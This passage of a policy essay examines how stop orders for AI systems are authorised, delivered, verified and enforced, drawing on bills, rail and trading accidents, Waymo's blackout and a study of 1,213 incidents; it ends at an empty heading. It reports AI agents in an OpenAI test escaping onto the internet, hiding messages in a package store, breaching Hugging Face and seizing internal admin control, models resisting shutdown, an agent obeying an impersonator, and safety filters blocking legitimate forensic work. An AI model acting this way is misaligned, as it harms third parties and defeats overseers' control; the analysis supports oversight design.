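In Congress, the main rival is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding their own substantive duties in these areas. An outline that Trahan published on 19 November would keep state laws that protect people better. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a revised version that would let the government block dangerous models, and two newer proposals that would do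 the same. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Blocking a release avoids many of the problems of halting a model that people already depend on, but it does not address dangers discovered afterwards.

### Abuse, collateral damage and borders

A government that can switch off a model can use the threat to punish a company it dislikes. The Californian court's finding of retaliation and the hostility around the June order make this risk hard to dismiss. Supporters of a statute can reply that the government took two models offline without one. A law with published triggers, a duty to report to Congress and a route to court would at least let a judge check an order against set criteria. This reply is persuasive only if review is quick, since Anthropic's models were back within three weeks and the Gulf companies gained little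 from winning.

A stop that reaches every user also harms people who have nothing to do with the danger. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some deployers have probably built it into work that can't wait, and withdrawing it abruptly could harm them more than the original flaw would. The Kill Switch Act would direct the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and the bill's milder measures would often be enough. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that blocking an internet address or restricting access may be enough against a criminal misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may call for several broader stops at once. In the first hours, officials will usually have to ask the developer which kind of incident they are facing.

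In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, as Hale (2026) reported in *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The quotation in the headline places those superintelligences in the US. The objection to a kill switch is that a country can shut down the computers on its own territory and still be harmed by a system running elsewhere.

Although this is a good argument against relying on a national switch, it does little to show that Britain shouldn't have one. Britain could still order its own banks or hospitals to disconnect a foreign model, and could halt any dangerous system in a British data centre. According to Perez, South Korea already has a law providing for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". British users of Fable lost access that Friday because of the June order, which came from a government they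 had not elected. Britain will need fallbacks for the next such order whether or not it has its own switch.

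## Whether a stop order reaches the system and takes effect

Whoever has the authority to override the system, a stop order works only if five steps succeed. Someone has to understand the alarm, reach a person who can act on it, show that the order is genuine, get the system to carry it out, and confirm that the system has stopped. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five work about 77% of the time. Even at 99% a step, the process fails about one time in twenty. The odds are likely to be worse in a real emergency, because whatever caused it may also have cut the phone line or flooded the control room with calls.

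### Detonators on the line

Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train used explosive charges, known as detonators, to warn the next train. According to Perez, the guard laid one a quarter of a mile behind the stalled train, one at half a mile, and three close together at three-quarters of a mile or more. The next train hit the group of three first, so that its driver would still be warned if one was a dud.

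The bang had only one meaning, and every driver knew to assume danger even if no other signal followed. The driver would therefore respond correctly even if the guard was hurt or hidden by fog.

Engine-drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen all had to carry detonators on duty, so whoever found an obstruction could usually give the warning himself. This was slow, because walking three-quarters of a mile takes about fifteen minutes, and faster trains needed a longer warning distance. Crews now call the signaller by radio or from a telephone beside the track. They can also clip a wire across both rails, which makes the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied and turn the signals protecting it to danger. The clip is better because nobody has to interpret a message or decide how to respond.

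### Four minutes at Holland Park

On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor drifted into a busy Central line train at Holland Park station in London. A passenger pulled the emergency alarm as the train was leaving, and the train stopped after about five metres with its front carriage partly in the tunnel. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed what happened next in *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014).

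The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. On his screen he could see someone on the platform pulling hard at the doors, which seemed consistent with a fight. While he talked to the passengers and then to the line controller, people in other carriages set off five more alarms. He took these for the original alarm sounding again. He also believed the whole train could hear him over the intercom, but it connected him to only one carriage at a time.

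The control room had information that would have corrected the driver's mistake. Staff at the previous station had reported a burning smell from the train, but the controller who took that call didn't at first connect it with the alarm, and nobody told the driver. The driver then walked back through the train to investigate, leaving his radio in the cab. The controllers could see on live video that passengers were climbing out, and they tried repeatedly to call him.

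About 13 people, including some children, climbed over the barriers between carriages. Perez says they got out onto the track, but according to RAIB, which drew on station video, they reached the platform. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train stopped. There were no reported injuries, and the fire brigade confirmed that the train was not on fire. The greatest danger was probably that someone would fall between the carriages while escaping.

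The alarm stopped the train as intended but communicated poorly with passengers. When the driver acknowledged it, the words "driver aware" lit up below the pulled handle, where most passengers couldn't see them. Passengers elsewhere heard nothing from him, though some heard the station's loudspeakers asking everyone to leave while the train doors stayed locked. One passenger began to fear that something had happened to the driver. A ten-second announcement to the whole train would probably have kept most people in their seats.

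The driver had twenty years' experience and had recently passed his assessments, but his training had covered only alarms from a single carriage. London Underground reviewed the design of the alarm equipment afterwards and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. It used the incident to train staff for some years, then dropped it from the syllabus. Railway Gazette reported the chief inspector of rail accidents' complaint about this after a very similar incident at another station. RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) describes that second incident. Smoke entered a departing train in May 2023, an alarm stopped it partly in the tunnel, and the doors stayed closed. About 100 of the 500 or so passengers got themselves out.

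### Reaching a car with nobody in it

When a car has no driver, a police officer has to give instructions to someone at the company that runs it. California's AB 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator (California Legislature, 2026). Its main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. The state's motor vehicle department also requires companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

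Officials can also send a "geofencing" message, an electronic order that marks out an area on the map. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, according to the law's summary on Plural Policy. A fire chief doesn't have to describe the problem to anyone or deal with cars one by one. But the two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, and a car that has broken down or has a fire hose across its path may still be there long afterwards. For such cars, the bill's April 2024 version would have required that a remote operator be able to disable the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024).

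Communication can also fail when too many requests arrive at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, six months before the rules took effect. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day. Waymo later said that its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice before it moves. The blackout produced so many of these requests that the answers came late, and the cars waited in the road.

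The cars treated a missing signal as a sign of danger, much as train drivers did in 1898. That rule suits a railway, where the guard can protect a stopped train from behind, but it works much less well at a junction, where a stopped car can hold up an ambulance. Waymo had also planned for cars to need help separately, a few at a time. When they all needed the same help for the same reason, a team large enough for an ordinary Saturday was too small.

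AB 1777 would have solved only part of this. Police officers can deal much more easily with a company that answers within 30 seconds, provided that the people answering the emergency line aren't also answering the cars. A geofencing message could have kept more cars from entering the blacked-out area, but the cars already waiting for a reply would still have needed one, or permission to proceed without it. Waymo chose to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which is probably more practical than employing enough people to handle the busiest night of the year.

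### Whose agents were they?

An officer dealing with a stalled Waymo can read the company's name on the car, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, left no company name. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said the underlying model was still unknown. The company had also reported the break-in to the police.

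The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face. OpenAI was a customer and wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data, according to its later technical report. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July by comparing the evidence each had. An alert the day before had led OpenAI's security staff to an account on another company's service where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that safeguards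 on the models had been deliberately reduced for the test.

It is unclear when Hugging Face first noticed the server name. But if OpenAI had asked on 17 July whether the agents could be its own, the two companies might have found out three days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the damage at Hugging Face, most of which happened between 11 and 13 July, but it might have helped OpenAI, where agents gained administrator control over part of its research infrastructure on 19 July.

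OpenAI had a better chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using an internal store of software packages as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff took it offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way onto the internet, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still hadn't understood what the message board meant.

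This resembles the mistake at Holland Park. The alarm promptly reached people who could act on it, but they found an ordinary explanation. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to scan networks, and people pulling at train doors during a carnival weekend might well be having a fight. In both cases, it would have been most useful to ask what else the same evidence could mean. At OpenAI, the answer mattered enough to justify pausing the test while someone investigated.

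Agents could carry an identifier and an emergency contact, so that anyone they cause problems for knows whom to call. This would work for an agent that sends wrong invoices or overloads a booking site. It would have done little for Hugging Face, because these agents worked through other people's accounts and relayed their traffic through public websites. In a case like that, the developer has to check whether the agents are its own. Any company running powerful agents could search its logs whenever someone reports an agent attack of unknown origin. It could also offer outsiders a phone line that is always staffed, as California now requires of driverless-car companies.

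California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, focus on notifying the government. Developers must tell "an authority" within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Perez points out that neither law specifies what the authority should then do, or ensures that it has the power or expertise to act.

### Checking that the order is genuine

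A real stop order may go unanswered if the person who receives it can't tell whether the sender is entitled to give it. Hugging Face had a similar problem while investigating the break-in. It asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruders' commands, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ended up using GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own servers.

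The opposite mistake is to believe anyone who claims to be the owner. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent obeyed a stranger who was using its owner's display name. It took him for the owner "primarily from the display name and conversational tone" and didn't check further.

How much proof an operator should require depends on what the order would do. Suppose a caller claims to be a customer's head of security and asks the operator to halt an agent. The operator could pause the agent for ten minutes on the caller's word and use the time to call back on a number the customer supplied when it signed the contract. This check wouldn't delay a genuine halt, and a hoax would stop the agent for only ten minutes. The operator should insist on full proof before deleting anything, handing over control or restarting the agent, and should limit how many pauses one caller can get without proof.

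This works when a short pause is harmless. An agent that balances an electricity grid or manages a patient's medication needs a stricter check, or a backup that can take over at once. If there is no time for a telephone call, the sender and receiver have to exchange credentials beforehand. California's two-minute limit for geofencing messages all but requires driverless-car companies to do this. They need to recognise a real message automatically, because anyone who could forge one could clear their cars out of whole neighbourhoods.

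### Six places to halt an AI agent

Even a genuine order has to reach the right part of the system. An agent's model and the program that carries out its requests often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places where someone could halt such an agent.

| Where to halt | Who usually controls it | What the halt does | What it leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer | Ends the flow of new instructions | Instructions already issued |
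| The connections to tools and services | The deployer | Cuts the agent off from a tool | The program, which may retry or find another route |
| The server running the program | The deployer or a cloud company | Shuts the program down | The model, which still serves others; someone can also start the program elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The developer | Ends the model's replies | The program, with some requests to tools already under way |
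| The computer chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Withholds processing power | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Turns the equipment off | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere; it may also corrupt the logs |

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent starts ordering a thousand of everything instead of ten. The shop rings the developer, which blocks the shop's access to the model. The agent makes no further decisions, but its program still has forty orders in a queue and places them. If the shop cancels the agent's password for the supplier's website, the orders there stop, but an agent that is still running may email the supplier instead. Shutting down the program's server stops the emails too, unless the cloud company has a service that automatically restarts failed programs. Meanwhile,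 the supplier keeps packing the orders it has already accepted until somebody rings to cancel them.

The shop would do best to cancel the agent's passwords first, because the agent needs them to affect anyone else. It could then shut down the program, block any automatic restart, and ask the developer to cut off the model in case a copy is running somewhere. It should leave the power on, since it will need the logs to see which orders to cancel. A chemical plant's engineers work out such a sequence before the plant opens. Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and other AI governance documents and found none that provides for halting an agent at several places at once. He also found that none of those in force covers the servers on which the agent runs, the chips or the power supply.

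The agents in OpenAI's tests relied on their message board to share passwords and techniques, so cutting off that channel was a partial stop. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 folders, or repositories, that the agents had been using to communicate.

A regulator may also send a stop order to a company that is legally responsible for a system but can't switch off its model. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the original developer's duties for that system, even though the original developer may still be running the model. The original developer must give the new firm information and reasonable technical access, but the purpose of this help is to show that the system complies with the rules, not to stop it.

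In laboratory tests, some AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, so the stop must not depend on the agent's cooperation. All six halts in the table can meet this condition. Typing an order into a chat window meets it only if other software intercepts the order before the model interprets it.

### Making sure that it has stopped

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec. He didn't set enough hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive then caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, its electrical breakers. The air pressure slowly leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train rolled towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, about seven miles away,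 where it derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

The engineer who stopped the train and the firefighters who shut down its locomotive must both have thought they were leaving it safe. Nobody had checked whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves. A system may stay stopped only because of something that the next person to arrive will reasonably turn off, so checking that it isn't moving is not enough. Canada's regulator later banned railways from leaving locomotives unattended on main track if they were coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods.

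With software, it can be hard even to know whether anything is still running. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that it had shut down every task involving the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found running with little traffic. There is no sign that this version did any harm, but the company didn't have a full list of the copies in use, and for up to six days it was wrong about whether its stop was complete.

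A message that the stop order has succeeded shows only that one program received it. Companies whose services the agent used can provide better evidence. If the agent used a company's payment account, the bank can check that no new payments are arriving. If it ran on rented servers, the cloud provider can check whether anything is still consuming computing power. Someone other than the person who carried out the stop should do these checks, and repeat them after an hour or a day in case the agent left a scheduled task behind. Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to decide, when they issue a shutdown order, how they will verify the shutdown. The EU's AI Act sets out who must inform whom when a system is dangerous, but Perez found nothing in it that requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

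The people an agent has affected also need to be told, because they have to do some of the remaining work. OpenAI could halt its agents but couldn't change the passwords on other people's accounts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more in other tests. It was still notifying the services' owners about two weeks after the attack and a week after announcing its own role.

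Some of this delay was unavoidable, since OpenAI had to search a huge number of actions to find out which accounts the agents had touched. Companies also have good reason not to alarm people before they know the facts. But an account owner can act on much less certainty than an investigator needs. The EU's rules for serious AI incidents give developers up to 15 days to report to the authorities in most cases, and 10 if someone has died. That may be reasonable for a regulator who wants a full report, but it is far too long for someone whose password an agent has copied, because the password will keep working after the agent has stopped.

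## Why awareness of the risk has not made anyone answerable

In a worldwide poll by the professional association ISACA, 56% of more than 3,400 technology auditors, security staff and similar professionals did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident (*Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026*, 2026). Another 32% believed their organisation could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would need longer.

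Few respondents reported having a procedure either. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Only 12% had one and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any process at 20%. That would leave 8% with a process they don't regularly test, unless the magazine mistook the share with an untested process for the total.

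In the worldwide sample, 28% said the board or executives would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 18% named the head of information or technology, and 13% named the head of information security. A fifth didn't know. ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026) gives separate figures for 681 respondents in Europe.

| Answer | Worldwide | Europe |
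|---|---|---|
| Don't know how quickly they could halt an AI system | 56% | 59% |
| Could halt it quickly | 32% (within an hour) | 21% (within half an hour) |
| Board or executives would be accountable | 28% | 38% |
| Don't know who would be accountable | 20% | 20% |

The two middle rows can't be compared fairly because the time limits differ and the European figure may include executives whom the worldwide figures list separately. In Oceania, half the respondents named boards and executive leadership, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

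An auditor who doesn't know how long a stop takes may have an engineer colleague who does, so the poll doesn't show that 56% of organisations would be unable to stop a system. ISACA also sells qualifications in auditing AI, which gives it some interest in alarming results. But the 32% who expected to stop a system within an hour were only estimating. More people could name a senior post that would take the blame (59%) than could give any halt time (39%). So in some organisations, an executive is nominally responsible for stopping a system, but the staff who check such things have never seen a stop work.

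### Where the 35% and the 60% come from

Two more alarming figures have spread through the trade press: 35% of organisations can't shut down a rogue AI agent, and 60% lack basic means of containing one. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn't Exist* (2026), a marketing post from a market-research company, presents both as "IDC research" and gives no source. The same numbers had already appeared in surveys by two companies that sell tools for managing AI or protecting data.

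The 35% figure comes from WRITER, which sells AI agents. With a research firm, it surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees between December 2025 and January 2026. According to the press release, 35% of the executives "aren't very confident" that they could shut down a rogue agent that was damaging their company. In April, WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) said they "couldn't immediately" do it. By May, *The 35% Problem* (Wondrasek, 2026) was reporting that 35% of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent, though it also called the survey's method unverified. WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) says that 23% of executives can't stop a rogue agent. That figure is closer to a measure of inability, but it too reflects only what executives believe about their own companies.

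The 60% figure comes from *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), a survey of 225 security, IT and risk leaders by Kiteworks, a data-security company. It found that 60% had no kill switch for AI agents, though 34% had one planned. Every organisation surveyed had agents on its roadmap, but some of the 60% may not have deployed any yet. The figure is also a year old, and Kiteworks expected the share without a kill switch to fall to between 26% and 36% by the end of 2026.

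A survey by the communications company Sinch suggests that the claims of helplessness are overstated. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of the enterprises surveyed had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it. Withdrawing a chatbot over a week is much easier than halting one in ten minutes, so the surveys don't strictly contradict each other. It is safe to conclude that at the end of 2025 many executives lacked confidence in their ability to stop an agent and many security teams lacked a dedicated way to do so, but neither number shows what share of companies would fail if they tried to stop one.

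In ISACA's worldwide poll, 45% of respondents called AI risk an immediate priority, but their concern does not make anyone answerable for stopping a system. A person is answerable when someone else can demand to know why they did or didn't stop it, and can impose a consequence if the answer is bad.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez studied what people did when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, as it stood in May 2026. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex read the reports on the other 1,400. Each model separately judged whether AI was central to the harm, whether anything stopped the system and, if not, whether anything could have. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he either decided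 the case himself or applied rules he had registered before resolving the full set.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80%. In the remaining 241, the company itself, a service provider, a regulator or a court usually stopped it. Technical cutoffs inside the system stopped it in only 32.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez found none in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340, someone had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something needed for a stop was missing, which he classified as legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

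"Legal authority" here means the power to make an operator switch off its system. In many of these cases the operator could have done so at any time, but nobody could compel it to. Perez's example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Journalists and researchers documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it in sentencing, with cautions, and no other body was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. The courts could have stopped using COMPAS without any new technology, but they needed a reason to stop, and nobody could require them to.

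### How far to trust the count

The two models agreed about 80% of the time on what, if anything, had stopped the system, but only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so two models can evidently make the same mistake.

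The 80% figure is not the share of emergencies that operators ignored. The database collects things that went wrong, so it is unlikely to include a stop that prevented harm. Many entries also concern a deepfake or a false statement, where the harm came from one piece of content and there was no continuing operation to halt. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. A security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete, but he counts Uber's suspension of its test programme as a stop, although it came after the death in Tempe.

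The count of 506 legal gaps is less robust because it depends heavily on one classification rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, reasoning that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material taken down and a remedy that worked across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those 249 as technical gaps, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen out such content beforehand, would reduce the share of the 632 cases in which legal authority was the missing element from 80% to about 41%.

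Perez's choice is still reasonable, because a legal duty can do a lot about this kind of harm without new invention. Since May 2026, a year after its enactment, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A victim no longer has to find a court willing to act before the copies spread. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act.

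### Why agents and physical harm are different

The pattern reverses when an AI system acts in the physical world or works with little supervision. Among cases of physical harm where a stop was possible but absent, Perez found a legal gap in 13 and a technical gap in 51. For systems he classed as agentic, which include driverless cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents, the counts were 5 legal and 30 technical.

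Speed explains much of why awareness of the risk has not made anyone answerable. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras couldn't distinguish from a bright sky, killing the driver. No regulator could have issued an order in the seconds available, so the only useful stop would have been one built into the car. A biased scoring system may run for years, which leaves ample time for an order if somebody has the power to give it.

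Older law probably explains some of the rest, because regulators could already ground aircraft and take cars off the road. In 2021, for example, California suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit without needing a new AI statute.

These numbers are small, and Perez did not plan the comparison in advance. Only 6 of the 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. Of the 51 physical cases, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems whose output hurt people, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

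Perez's study contains 120 incidents with agentic systems. Somebody or something stopped the system in 38 of them, a higher rate than for simpler tools. In another 35, a stop was possible but absent. In the remaining 47, a stop was available and nobody used it. Those 47 make up 57% of the agentic incidents in which the system was not stopped, while the equivalent share across the whole study is 35%. The 57% is probably somewhat too high, because Perez put many doubtful cases in this category. Even so, it suggests that building a stop into an agent is not enough, and that someone also needs a strong reason to use it.

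### Seven instruments out of forty

Of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything.

| Instrument | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A built-in means of halting high-risk systems; suspension by deployers who suspect a risk; removal from the market by authorities |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that it has disabled the labelling of AI-made content |
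| China's rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend a service that refuses to correct itself |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat; regulators can order a stop if corrections fail |
| South Korea's informatization act | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent death or injury |
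| South Korea's AI act (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a violation, after an investigation |
| Vietnam's AI law (2025) | Companies must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; state agencies can require it |

Only the EU act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law target a system in operation. The other laws mostly target a service or someone's right to use it. Even in the EU, the company's own staff control the stop button, and no public authority can order them to use it. In Korea, the recipient of a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause to refuse, but any of dozens of officials could make the request, so none of them has a particular duty to be ready.

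Some of the penalties are too small to matter to a large company. Fines under China's 2026 rules stop at 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), even when people have been harmed. The EU has a more serious penalty for general-purpose models, which underlie many different products. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw such a model and, if the developer doesn't comply, can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

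American law offers the least here. The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. Twelve states have passed thirteen statutes on companion chatbots. These statutes require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires the operator to end or pause the conversation. A California bill that did not pass would have required the chatbot to stop replying after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had read the exchange.

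Perez excluded from the count rules for existing activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so a driverless car or an automated trading system may face much stricter duties than the table suggests. The exclusion is a fair way to define a study of AI law, but it leaves out some of the strongest law and the best examples of answerability.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares and handled many small investors' orders for other brokers. The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a new programme for such orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written software to take part. In October 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued an order describing what went wrong.

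Knight used eight servers to send orders to the exchanges. A technician installed the new software on seven of them but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Years earlier, Knight had also moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

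Trading opened at 9:30. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it made some four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had lost more than $460 million by the time it disposed of the shares.

Knight had received a warning. From about 8:01 that morning, its computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble started, technicians tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

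The SEC's case rested on a rule it adopted in 2010, before the accident. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Brokers must manage these controls directly and review them every year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control at the last point before orders left the firm. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Its written procedures gave staff too little guidance on installing software or responding to an incident. Its chief executive's 2012 certificate did not state that the controls complied with the rule.

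Knight paid a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

The $12 million fine added almost nothing as a deterrent to Knight, because it was less than 3% of what the company had already lost. That loss forced Knight to seek emergency funding within days, and a rival took it over the following year. The rule had also failed to prevent the accident, though it had been in force for about a year.

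The SEC's case against Knight was valuable because the SEC only had to show that the controls and procedures the rule required were missing, without proving that any particular technician should have shut the system down at 9:40. The SEC also published the details, so every other broker could check its own servers for the same faults. Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss from its mistake, but when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems or sends a stranger's records to the wrong address, most of the loss falls on others. The company that ran the agent then has much less reason of its own to prepare, so a penalty matters more.

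### Europe's rule on kill functions

Since January 2018, the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders, on any or all of the exchanges they are connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that they can halt only the faulty part.

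Under another article, compliance staff, whose job is to see that the firm follows the law, must at all times have direct contact with those who can use the kill function, or be able to use it themselves. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the staff who monitor trading. The firm must periodically test its communication channels, including its arrangements for contacting people outside trading hours, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time. Alerts from the monitoring system must arrive within five seconds of the event.

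This is far more specific than the AI Act's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority. An inspector can ring the out-of-hours number and see who answers, but has no such simple test for authority.

A kill function only cancels orders that haven't gone through, so Knight would still have owned any shares it had bought before someone used the function. A faulty algorithm may also send new orders as soon as the old ones are cancelled. The regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithms too, without causing disorder in the market.

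Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and in 2024 two regulators used them to fine Citigroup's London trading business a total of £61.6 million. In May 2022 a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered the wrong figure and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked part of it, but $189 billion reached a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up listing hundreds of warnings without reading them all.

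In this case a person did stop the system before the algorithm had completed 1% of the order it had received. The regulators still penalised Citigroup for being poorly prepared, because proper controls would have rejected the order outright and proper monitoring would have caught the problem sooner.

### Duty, record, inspection and penalty

Trading firms are answerable because the law combines four things that organisations using AI often have separately, if at all. A duty sets out what a particular firm or person must be able to do. A record shows what happened and who was responsible. An inspection lets someone outside the team check the record against the duty, and a penalty gives the firm a reason to care about the result. If any one of these is missing, the other three are much less effective.

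Suppose a delivery company lets an AI agent reroute its lorries and requires the shift manager to pause the agent within ten minutes of a serious alert. If the company keeps no record of when alerts arrived, the manager can always claim that an alert came late. A log that the agent can edit is no better, so the company has to keep the log where the agent can't reach it. If nobody compares the alerts with the pauses, a manager who ignores every alert looks the same as one who answers them all. And if an inspector finds thirty ignored alerts and nothing happens, the next manager will learn that the duty is optional.

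American regulators have had trouble with inspection. Everalbum trained a facial-recognition model on customers' photographs without proper consent, and in 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete the model. The duty was clear and the penalty serious, since the company had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. But as Perez points out, an outsider can't readily check that every copy of a model is gone. A company that lied would face the penalty only if someone found a remaining copy.

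Most recent promises by AI companies carry no penalty if broken. On 29 September 2026 the US president and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that recommends four layers of internal and external controls and audits. The president told reporters, "I think it's morally binding." The accord contains no provision for halting a system, so even a thorough audit could leave nobody with the power to act on its findings.

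Organisations can put the four parts together without legislation. A customer can write them into a contract, with a right to inspect the logs and a price reduction if the supplier misses an agreed halt time. A board can do something similar internally by sending in an auditor who doesn't report to the head of the AI project. These versions are weaker than law because the people who set the penalty can also waive it, and a board under pressure to show results from AI may well do so. They also don't help outsiders, who have no contract to enforce if the agent harms them.

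### Needless stops and concealment

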